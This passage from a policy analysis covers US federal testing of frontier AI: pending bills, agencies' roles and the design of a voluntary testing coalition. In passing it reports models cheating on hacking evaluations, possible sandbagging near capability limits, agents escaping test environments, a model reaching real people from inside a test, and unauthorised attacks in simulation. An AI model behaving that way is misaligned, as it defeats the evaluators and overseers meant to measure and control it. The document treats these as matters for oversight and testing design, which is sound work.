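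Hegseth cut the office's staff and budget, and officials later made its findings harder to find. These changes weakened the office without anyone having to falsify a test. Congress responded with a law requiring an adequate budget request for the office, but Warren and Representative Donald Norcross say the Pentagon is not complying.

NIST's AI testing centre would be easier to weaken than the weapons office. It has a much smaller budget, and a commerce secretary re-established it under a new name in 2025. It also seems to have no comparable duty to publish an annual report. The weapons office's legal duties did at least give the auditors something to measure the cuts against.

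### A tester that answers to Congress

In spring 2026, auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The auditors describe the information as not new, so the test is better evidence of how well the safeguards work than of how much the products add to an attacker's abilities.

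Because the office works for Congress, a cabinet secretary can't order it to withhold a report. Its auditors published a report on four American products while NIST's centre was publishing none devoted to American models. They tested the products covertly, so no developer could refuse access or prepare for the tests. The report names the products but labels their results A to D, which spares the companies an embarrassing direct comparison but makes the report less useful to customers.

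The auditors answer to Congress rather than the White House, so they are still subject to political direction. Members of Congress decide much of what they study. The Senate Armed Services Committee asked for the review of the weapons office, and the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) asked in a March 2026 letter how violent extremists use AI and how the government responds. A committee could choose questions to embarrass an opponent or avoid ones that would annoy a donor. But Congress has two chambers and members of both parties, so a subject that one committee ignores may interest another. By contrast, a White House that wants to suppress a result at NIST has fewer people to persuade.

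The auditors cannot replace the seven bodies. Their covert test covered products already on sale, with the safeguards on, so it could not measure what a model can do without those safeguards. They ran the test in the spring, but the report is dated 16 October and became public on 18 November, by which time developers had released newer models. The auditors also can't make anyone act. According to Warren and Norcross, by August 2026 the Pentagon had addressed none of the 13 recommendations in a December 2025 report on weapons testing.

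They may be more useful as auditors of the testers. The review of the weapons office took about six months and showed how much capacity the office had lost. A similar review of NIST's centre could show whether the centre has withheld finished reports on American models.

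## What bills in Congress would assign to these bodies

None of the seven bodies can make a developer hand over a model or delay its release, and testing under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. Several proposals in Washington would change this, but none had become law by 5 December 2026. The proposals differ most over who would run the tests and who could stop a release.

| Proposal | Who would test | Who could stop a release | Status on 5 December 2026 |
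|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Energy Department | Nobody, if the developer cooperates | Introduced in September 2025, referred to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | Introduced in July as H.R. 9925, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Commerce Department, which must approve each release | New Senate bill |
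| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators | A court, at the government's request | Leaked in October, partly being rewritten |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal examiners inside companies | Not specified | Policy paper, not a bill |

### A programme in the Energy Department

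The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give the Energy Department 90 days to start a programme for testing advanced AI systems. Developers of these systems would have to take part and hand over, on request, their code, training data, model weights and details of how they trained the model. A developer that refused could not release its system and would be fined at least $1 million a day.

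This would solve the access problem that limits most government testers, but it would create another copy of the weights that thieves could steal.

The bill would ban release if a developer didn't cooperate, but not if its model did badly, so a company could get an alarming report from the department and release the model anyway. The department might be able to delay the release by asking for more material, but the programme would mainly collect evidence for Congress. The energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

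The department would also have to report on whether models deceive their operators, copy themselves or escape control. None of the seven bodies now tests for these behaviors regularly. The bill provides no money. The testing would be classified, and the bill requires reports to developers and Congress but not to the public.

### Private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act is a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives the July version's number as H.R. 9925. Under that version, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license "independent verification organisations". The largest developers, defined as companies with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, would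 each have to retain one.

The verifier would have access to unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate. The bill defines precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a hard judgement for a private firm, which might have to weigh possible medical discoveries against a small chance of a pandemic. A very dangerous model could also pass if it were useful enough.

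A catastrophic risk is a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A verifier that found such a risk imminent would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The secretary could then restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days at a time on a full one. An order could cover development and use inside the company as well as release, and breaking it could cost up to $10 million a day per violation. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

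Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. That would make it harder to repeat the June 2026 export-control directive against Anthropic, at least if officials cited that kind of risk.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter *Transformer*, compares FRONTIER with the MONITOR and SAFE AI acts and calls it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on these subjects, but the revision leaves stronger state laws in place.

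Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses private verifiers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The difference matters most if the regulator is short of staff. An overworked office would let some dangerous models through under FRONTIER, where a model goes on sale unless the secretary acts, and would delay safe ones under MONITOR.

The draft that Anthropic circulated in October is closer to FRONTIER. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives its main terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That condition would not stop a developer from replacing an evaluator after unfavorable results. The government could block a model only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more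 than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Nuclear and chemical weapons are not on that list, so a finding by the NNSA's specialists might not be grounds for blocking a model.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Some of this criticism also applies to the July FRONTIER Act, which has a similar threshold and rules out other federal action on the same grounds. But FRONTIER lets the secretary act first and defend the order afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a court first. A few days in court could be too long for an open-weight model. Anthropic initially defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies", but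 by 20 October it had promised to rewrite part of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Private verification would leave most of the seven bodies with little to do. MITRE's centres and the national laboratories would be poor candidates for a licence because of the limits on FFRDCs competing with private companies. The July FRONTIER Act would let verifiers subcontract specialised work, so a weapons laboratory could perhaps test AI systems for nuclear risks under a subcontract if the Energy Department agreed. NIST might have more influence, because developers' safety plans would have to draw on widely accepted national practices, many of which NIST writes.

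### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) would have government staff do the testing. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments from experts (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

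According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, evaluators based at the companies would test models before the companies used them internally and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Testing before internal use would improve on the present arrangements, because a model can get out of control before its release.

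The draft would also let NIST's AI testing centre require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit would be hard to enforce because a developer near it would want its next model to score badly, so the testers would have to work much harder to bring out what the model can do.

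The draft's biggest problem, in their view, is that it would take effect too slowly. The secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the law passed. Even a law signed in January 2027 would not take full effect until the summer of 2028.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy paper from November, also proposes resident examiners. It names no author, so readers can't judge whose interests it might serve. The paper first proposes a common scale of hazard levels, modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would set the levels together within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks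 and loss of control, and each level would require its own safeguards.

A model that could help a novice with a few steps of making a pathogen might fall into a middle level, which would require filters on biology questions and protection against criminal hackers. A model that could guide the whole process might fall into the top level, where the developer would have to protect the weights against foreign states.

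This is a sensible way to link test results to precautions, and it makes more use of the seven bodies' different skills than the other proposals do. But the comparison with germs is imperfect because a model's abilities can change after release, when someone writes a better prompt or connects it to new software. Testers would therefore have to keep checking the model's level.

Federal examiners would work at the leading developers, with full access to facilities and models, much as the Pentagon stations inspectors in weapons factories. They would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions. The paper doesn't specify which agency would employ them or whether they could stop a release. It proposes civil liability for companies that knowingly hide serious risks in AI for high-risk military and intelligence work.

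### Commerce or Energy as host

Of these sponsors, only Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department. The department has long experience with dangerous technology, and it has the classified computers and weapons specialists needed to test AI systems for nuclear risks. But its laboratories are large customers of the companies they would test, and the programme would cover much more than nuclear weapons.

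NIST, in the Commerce Department, has more experience measuring frontier models than the Energy Department and already has agreements with five developers. OpenAI also prefers Commerce, and its June proposal would make a stronger version of NIST's centre the government's main institution for frontier AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The drawbacks are the centre's tiny budget, its duty to help American companies compete abroad and the reported order to stop publishing. Moving the work to Energy would not remove the political pressure, because both secretaries answer to the president.

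Making NIST a regulator could also harm its other work. Companies share problems with it partly because it can't punish them. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would have had NIST's centre run the private auditor scheme, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The July FRONTIER Act instead gave that job to the new under secretary, which would let NIST write the methods while someone else handled enforcement.

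Commerce seems the better host because most of the dangers these bills address don't involve nuclear secrets, and a law could require Energy to carry out the nuclear tests.

### Who should do the testing

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that government staff should do the testing first because there is not yet an independent private market for it. Approved private firms could gradually take over, but the government would keep the power to act if they failed. This order makes sense because licensing testers does little to ensure good testing until someone in government knows enough to recognise bad testing.

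Government staff are expensive, though. Liu's estimate for using FFRDCs as assessors works out at roughly $0.5–0.9 million per person a year. At that rate, ten evaluators at each of five developers would cost about $25–45 million a year, well over twice the reported budget of NIST's centre. Evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may also come to share its views or hope for a job there. Moving them between companies every year or two would reduce these risks.

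Private firms could hire faster and pay more, but a developer that chooses its own verifier can choose a lenient one. The July FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. The reports might expose a lack of independence without correcting it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would address the cause of the problem.

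Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Department would set the standards, run the tests and decide on the results. Developers and Congress would both know which agency was responsible. But an agency that does all three can hide its own mistakes, as critics say of the NSA. Several testers reporting to one decision-maker would probably work better. Disagreements between testers would help the decision-maker judge how uncertain a result is, and having only one decision-maker would avoid the delays that arise when regulators disagree.

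### The case against mandatory testing

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The burden depends on the test. Few developers could call a quick hacking assessment like Kimi K3's ruinous, but requiring a full uplift study before every release would delay models by months.

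A second objection is that federal rules might be added to state ones without replacing them. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that a federal law could help consumers and industry only if it replaced the states' rules. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would all leave stronger state laws in force. Supporters reply that Congress might otherwise replace strong state laws with a weak federal one. ARI (2026) and other groups made this argument in a September letter to Senate leaders, which also called for mandatory independent audits. Both sides have a point, but a shared federal test would spare developers some duplication if states agreed to accept its results.

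Mandatory testing would also give legal force to uncertain measurements. For example, a legal threshold could easily fall between GLM-5.2's two ExploitBench scores. This is a good reason for a law to allow an "undetermined" result, as Liu's plan does, and a second test. The uncertainty doesn't justify leaving testing voluntary, because voluntary scores are just as uncertain and a company can refuse to be tested.

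The hardest objection to answer is that American law has little power over models released abroad. If a Chinese company publishes an equally capable open-weight model a few months later, delaying an American one gains only those months. That time would still help with fixing software flaws, but much less with preventing biological attacks, because defences against them take longer to put in place.

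Some large developers now want mandatory testing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of models that define the frontier before they are released. Microsoft also wants the rules to build on practices already emerging in the industry, which would benefit the company because it helped develop them.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Senator Mark Warner said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

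Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress convenes in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control the new Congress, so Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, may lead that committee, which would handle many of these bills. Her October principles include mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). President Trump, who in September called talk of AI destroying humanity a hoax, could still veto a bill.

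The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. If the developers comply, a private auditing market will exist before Congress has decided who may audit and who should pay the auditors.

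## How a coalition could start with only some of the bodies

The seven bodies can test models together without waiting for Congress. Some of them already cooperate under voluntary agreements. These agreements could support a modular coalition, in which each body takes a separate task under shared rules, so work can begin before all have joined.

### The agreements that already exist

| Agreement | Who takes part | Began | Position in late 2026 |
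|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce–Energy memorandum | NIST and the Energy Department, including the NNSA | August 2024 | Runs until about August 2029 unless one side leaves |
| TRAINS task force | More than ten agencies, with NIST's AI testing centre in the chair | November 2024 | Active in May 2026, but with few public results |
| Incident practices | NIST's centre, the NSA and CISA | October 2026 | Current and voluntary |
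| British partnership | NIST's centre and UK AISI | April 2024 | Active, with a joint test in July 2026 |
| International network | Ten members, including the United States | November 2024 | Active, with a meeting and a guide in July 2026 |
| OpenMined agreement | NIST's centre and a non-profit | March 2026 | Research, with no published results |

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* divides AI testing between the Energy and Commerce departments. Energy leads both classified and unclassified tests for nuclear and radiological threats, and carries out both kinds for chemical and biological threats. Commerce, through NIST, leads most other unclassified testing. NIST's responsibilities include hacking, chemistry and biology. They also include autonomy and loss of control, on which NIST has had the lead since 2024 but which none of the seven bodies tests for regularly.

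Commerce also leads negotiations on behalf of both departments for access to companies' models. The Energy Department promises its "best effort" to give NIST time on its supercomputers and cloud testbeds, and intends to share classified results in briefings with NIST staff who have the right clearances.

The memorandum is not legally binding and transfers no money, and either side can leave with 30 days' notice. It cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked. The revocation did not cancel the memorandum, because its legal authority comes from older statutes.

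TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security, brings in more agencies. Its founders included the NSA, the Pentagon's AI office, CISA, the National Institutes of Health and ten national laboratories, among them Livermore, Los Alamos, Sandia and Oak Ridge, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024). DARPA, IARPA, MITRE and RAND were not listed. Contractors run nearly all the laboratories, so their inclusion is a useful precedent for admitting MITRE's research centres.

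In 2026 the task force mainly serves to let other agencies join NIST's tests. Their evaluators may take part in a test and regularly give feedback through TRAINS, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Only a few of the evaluations have led to public reports. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that TRAINS has not disclosed its benchmarks either. Outsiders therefore don't know how well the agencies cooperate.

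The incident practices of October 2026 are the most recent joint work by NIST, NSA and CISA. They apply to organisations that evaluate AI agents as well as those that train them, so a coalition's own testers should follow them. The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires, using disposable computers, and blocking network traffic except to an approved list of addresses. Testers should expect agents to find and exploit any mistake in the set-up, and should be able to shut an agent down quickly.

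Even these three agencies have published slightly different definitions of an incident. The NSA (2026) describes a control incident as an agent taking significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The joint document also counts actions that affect nobody outside the organisation. An escape from a test environment that went no further than the tester's own network would clearly count under the joint document but might not under the NSA's description. A coalition should use the joint document's definition, because an escape that does no harm is still a useful warning.

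### Testing with the British and other governments

NIST's centre has worked with its British counterpart, UK AISI, for longer than with most American agencies. Their April 2024 agreement covers joint testing, sharing research and access to models, and exchanging staff. UK AISI says the two jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release that autumn. In September 2025 both were helping Anthropic and OpenAI find weaknesses in their systems, according to UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

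The assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI in July 2026 shows that two governments can agree on a detailed result within a week. They reported that the model never gained full control of the target program in 41 attack-building tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. But the institutes issued a single set of scores, so readers can't tell whether either team would have got the same result alone. Their separate tests of GLM-5.2 were a better check, so members of a coalition should test separately and publish jointly.

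The wider international network mostly produces guidance. It took its present name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a British government press release. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 and plan to work next on testing AI agents. American participation also has a political purpose. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the centre will "advocate for U.S. interests" there. This won't necessarily distort a method that ten governments can inspect, but it is a reason to let other members check American results.

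### Testing without sharing secrets

In any coalition, one member may have secret test questions while a developer has a secret model. The OpenMined agreement addresses this problem. OpenMined is a non-profit that writes software for computing across organisations that don't want to show each other their data. With PySyft, its best-known program, a tester typically sends code to the machine that holds the protected material, and the owner approves what comes back.

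NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes research covering tests in which the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. The NNSA and Anthropic solved a similar problem by hand, using synthetic prompts to build the nuclear classifier. Software could make such exchanges routine, but an owner who can approve what leaves the machine can also withhold an embarrassing score, so the access agreement would have to prohibit that.

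### Essential and optional functions

A first test should begin with a decision that somebody has to make, as the French evaluation institute recommends for testers with limited resources, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The testers should know who will use the result and what score would change that person's next step. They should start with a light test before paying for a deeper one.

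A test of one danger requires access to the model, a written method, expertise on that danger, a secure place to run the test, a separate check and a published summary. Three members could cover all of these. Two could run a test and repeat it, but one of them would then be checking a method it had written itself.

Everything else can wait until the coalition has started. Nuclear specialists are essential when testing an AI system on nuclear topics, but a test about power systems can go ahead without them. Trials with human participants, research contests and prizes all improve testing over time, but they take too long to require before starting. The power to stop a release would make the test results matter more, but no member has it, and Congress would have to grant it.

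### What the members would have to share

The test protocol matters most. It would fix the tasks, the prompts, the agent's tools, the scoring and the amount of computing the model may use. The computing limit matters because UK AISI found that raising the usual limits changes how capable an agent appears. UK AISI also found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so the protocol needs a rule for when a model passes a task by exploiting a fault in the test.

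All the bodies should score tests the same way. When two bodies test the same model to check each other, they should also use the same prompts and settings. Otherwise they can't tell whether a gap between their scores comes from the prompts or from a mistake. If the bodies adapt the prompts to the model, they should do so before the main test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the international network's guide, recommends recording each change, the reason for it and its effect.

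All testers should report their results in the same format. At a minimum, each would state the exact model version, whether its safeguards were on, how many tasks it attempted and solved, the statistical error, and any departure from the protocol. The verdict would be that the model is above the agreed threshold, below it, or too close to call.

Every member that holds a copy of the weights should protect them at least as well as the developer does, and every tester should follow the October incident practices. UK AISI saw the need for such precautions in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 reached real people from inside a hacking test. The institute has since changed its security and says more work remains.

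Before anyone assigns the work, members would also declare any contracts with the developer, gifts from people with a stake in it, and plans by their parent department to use the model. Barring every member with a connection would leave almost nobody, since the national laboratories use several companies' models. A more practical rule would require at least one of the two testers to have no significant tie to the developer.

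The publication rule should require members to set a release date before the test begins. On that date they would publish a summary, whether the result was good or bad, and list the kinds of detail they had withheld, which could include attack methods and the test questions. AI tests on nuclear topics would need an exception, because the NNSA has good reasons never to comment on its results.

Finally, the members need terms for joining and leaving. A new tester could first run the protocol on an open-weight model with a known score, and its results would count only after it had reproduced that score. The memorandum's 30 days' notice is too short, because a member that disliked an early result could give notice on the first day of a 30-day test and be gone before publication. A better rule would let members leave at any time but require them to finish any test they had started and hand over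 the logs.

A memorandum could record all these rules within weeks, but it would not fund the work. If two testing sites each needed six people for a month, a test would take one staff-year. At the rate implied by Liu's estimate for FFRDC assessors, that would cost about $0.5–0.9 million, or 5–9% of the reported yearly budget of NIST's centre. NIST would need a separate interagency agreement to pay the laboratory, and it could afford only a few such tests a year without new money.

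### A hypothetical test in 30 days

In this invented case, a developer plans to release a closed model that is good at using software tools, and power companies want to know whether it could disrupt the computers that control a substation. NIST obtains access to the model and writes the test protocol. Livermore, which already has testbeds for AI in power systems, runs the main test, and an FFRDC repeats it on new tasks.

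| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| Before day 1 | NIST agrees access terms and a publication date. Livermore writes 200 tasks, and the FFRDC writes 60 to the same specification without seeing Livermore's. |
| 1–5 | NIST checks the model's version, tries out prompts on practice tasks and then freezes the protocol. |
| 6–17 | Livermore and the FFRDC run their tests separately. If one has a question about the protocol, NIST sends the answer to both. |
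| 18–21 | Both read the transcripts for cheating and technical faults, then send NIST their scores at the same moment. |
| 22–26 | NIST compares the results and asks for reruns where something looks wrong. The developer may correct factual errors. |
| 27–30 | NIST sends the full report to the developer and TRAINS, and publishes the summary. |

A month is enough only because much of the work is done beforehand. If NIST had to negotiate access and Livermore had to write its tasks during that month, there might be no time left for a second test.

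Suppose the model solves 62 of Livermore's 200 tasks (31%) and 15 of the FFRDC's 60 (25%). The gap is 6 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 200 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.065

or about 6.5 points. Chance alone could easily produce a gap this small, so the results are compatible. The 95% range for the true difference runs from about −7 to +19 points.

That is weaker than confirmation. If the true difference were 10 points, a comparison of this size would miss it about two times in three. With 200 new tasks instead of 60, the standard error would fall to about 4.5 points. It could never fall below 3.3 points, however many tasks the FFRDC wrote, because Livermore's own score would still be uncertain. The calculation also treats every task as independent evidence. If 20 tasks used the same simulated substation, the real standard error would be larger.

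If the model had instead solved 9 of the FFRDC's 60 tasks, the gap would be 16 points, nearly three times its standard error. The FFRDC's tasks might be harder, the model might have seen tasks like Livermore's in training, or one of the testers might have made a mistake. To find out, the FFRDC could rerun some of Livermore's original tasks. If it got the same outcome as Livermore on nearly all of them, the tasks would explain the gap. If it didn't, someone would have to compare the two set-ups to find what differed. The protocol should reserve a few days for this.

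Since the original results are compatible and the tasks follow one specification, NIST could combine the results. The model solved 77 of 260 tasks, or about 30%, with a 95% range of roughly 24% to 35%. If the members had agreed to warn power companies about any model above 20%, this model would clearly qualify for a warning. With a threshold of 30%, the result would be too close to call, and NIST could ask for more tasks.

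The warning could go out through the Energy Department's cybersecurity office, which already works with the companies that run the grid. The companies would learn that the model can solve a fair share of simulated attacks under stated conditions, but not how likely an attack is or whether their own defences would stop one.

### What DARPA, IARPA and RAND would add

The coalition would run out of unseen tasks first. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer may be able to see all 260 tasks by the end of the test, so the next test would need new ones. DARPA could pay university teams to write them, or offer prizes for good ones. Its programmes are slow, so this would help with models a year or two away.

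IARPA could use planted faults, as in its trojan contests, to measure how often the testers miss a dangerous ability. This matters especially for a coalition because a shared protocol can lead all the testers to make the same mistake. If two testers each miss a planted ability 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. But if the mistakes come from a bad prompt in the shared protocol, both could miss it almost 20% of the time, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

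RAND would help interpret the score. It could run a trial to see whether people who know nothing about power systems can carry out an attack with the model's help, and whether specialists benefit more from that help. The trial would take months, so its result would inform the threshold for later models. RAND staff could also look for flaws in the first test's transcripts, as they did with the Active Site experiment.

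The NSA could also join later, or only receive the results. It already has its own classified process for hacking, and it would help the coalition a good deal just by telling members, in a classified setting, whether their public tasks resemble real attacks. MITRE could compare the findings with its incident reports, even if another FFRDC had done the repeat test.

### If NIST withdrew

Losing Livermore would stop the work on power systems but leave the rest of the coalition intact. Without the FFRDC, nobody would repeat the tests, but the members could still publish the results if they clearly labelled them as unrepeated. Losing NIST would do far more damage, because its centre has the access agreements with five developers, chairs TRAINS, works with the British institute and publishes most of the unclassified results. Under the memorandum, the centre also negotiates access for the Energy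 Department.

The remaining members could keep testing open-weight models, which they can do without anyone's permission. The Energy Department could also make its own arrangements with developers, since the memorandum doesn't prevent this and the NNSA began red-teaming Claude before the memorandum existed. But each department would then negotiate separately, and differences in secrecy terms and model versions would soon make their results hard to compare.

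The members could prepare for this with fairly little effort. They could give a second body copies of the protocol and all logs, and name a deputy with the authority to publish. Access agreements could let the Energy Department take over a test if NIST stopped partway through. Developers would have to agree to that, and some might refuse, so NIST would be wise to ask before the first test, while everyone still expects the arrangement to last.

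### Access without the power to compel it

A coalition can't make a developer hand over a model. Companies could cooperate when they expect a good result and find a reason to delay when they don't. The published tests would then make the industry look safer than it is.

Voluntary access has worked better than this objection suggests. NIST's centre completed more than 40 evaluations without any legal power, and developers often gave it versions of their models with reduced safeguards. Political pressure has also increased. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). President Trump called it "morally binding".

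The coverage is patchy, however. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, but Meta and Nvidia are not among the five developers whose access agreements NIST has announced. Microsoft has an agreement but did not sign the accord. The coalition could at least publish a list of major models showing which it had tested, which it had asked to test and which developers had declined. Developers would then have some reason to agree, because a refusal would be public. A developer that expected a very bad result might still refuse, and only a law could change that.

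### Choosing the mildest tester

With several testers available, a developer might approach all of them and pick the one with the easiest questions. Members could prevent this by agreeing that all requests would go through NIST, which would assign the testers, and that no member could offer a private test of the same danger before release.

A coalition of only some of the bodies could not stop a developer from having its system tested elsewhere. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the task force may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. A developer could then cite a pass from an organisation it helped to run. The coalition's best response would be to publish its protocol outline and result format, so that customers and journalists could question an industry test that used fewer tasks or left the safeguards on.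 This would work only if people compared the two tests.

### Who is responsible when something goes wrong

When three bodies share a test, each can blame the others for a mistake. If the model later causes a blackout, NIST could say that Livermore chose the wrong tasks, and Livermore could say that it followed NIST's protocol. The coalition can remedy this by putting one named official in charge of each function and one in charge of the final report, and by keeping enough of the record for an auditor to find the mistake.

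Responsibility for handling AI incidents within the government has become unclear. CISA helped write the October practices, which advise developers to notify the government of incidents. Yet *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA had no visible part in the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump announced that month. The task force is now building its own reporting system for AI companies, under a defence undersecretary, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A company with an agent loose on somebody's network should not have to work out whom to call. The coalition should name one contact for incidents during its tests and make that person responsible for telling everyone else.

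### Secrecy

A coalition that includes intelligence and weapons agencies could become a larger version of the NSA's secret framework. Each new member brings its own reasons for withholding information, and the group may adopt the most secretive member's rules. This risk seems realistic because few reports from NIST's 40 evaluations are public.

The best protection is to keep the classified work separate. The power systems example would use an unclassified protocol, and the NSA could add a secret test with its own report. A public list of the unclassified tests, with their publication dates, would also make a missing summary obvious.

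An order from above could still stop publication. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026) says the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told NIST's centre to stop its public reports in June. The article appeared on a minor investment site, so the attribution needs better evidence. If it is right, an official outside NIST's department can override a publication date NIST has promised.

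The British institute is outside that chain of command and has continued to publish on American models. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had. An agreement that let the British publish their own repeat of an American test would make a result much harder to suppress, but it might also make Washington less willing to share models with them.

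### Members who answer to the same president

NIST, the NSA, the Energy Department, DARPA and IARPA all belong to the executive branch, so a president who wanted a particular result could pressure every federal member at once. The Super Intelligence Force brings some of these lines of authority together. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and so heads IARPA's parent office. Emil Michael, a vice chair, is a senior official in the department that contains DARPA and the NSA. The task force formally began work on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Stan.

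The commerce secretary already influences the terms of testing. NIST says it renegotiated its earlier access agreements to reflect the secretary's directives. Taking part in tests also doesn't protect a developer from the rest of the government. In March 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a security risk even though the company was cooperating with NIST's tests, as an analyst pointed out to CIO Dive. A developer might reasonably fear that if it showed a weakness to one coalition member, another would use that weakness against it. The access agreement should therefore allow test results to be used only for safety, except when there is an immediate danger to the public.

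A member from outside the executive branch would help with this problem more than an FFRDC, which would help only a little because the government pays for its work. More federal agencies would not help at all. RAND could review the transcripts with money from a foundation that has no stake in the developer, and Congress's auditors could check whether every test on the public list had led to a report. Neither could stop a president from closing the coalition, but both could tell the public what it had found.
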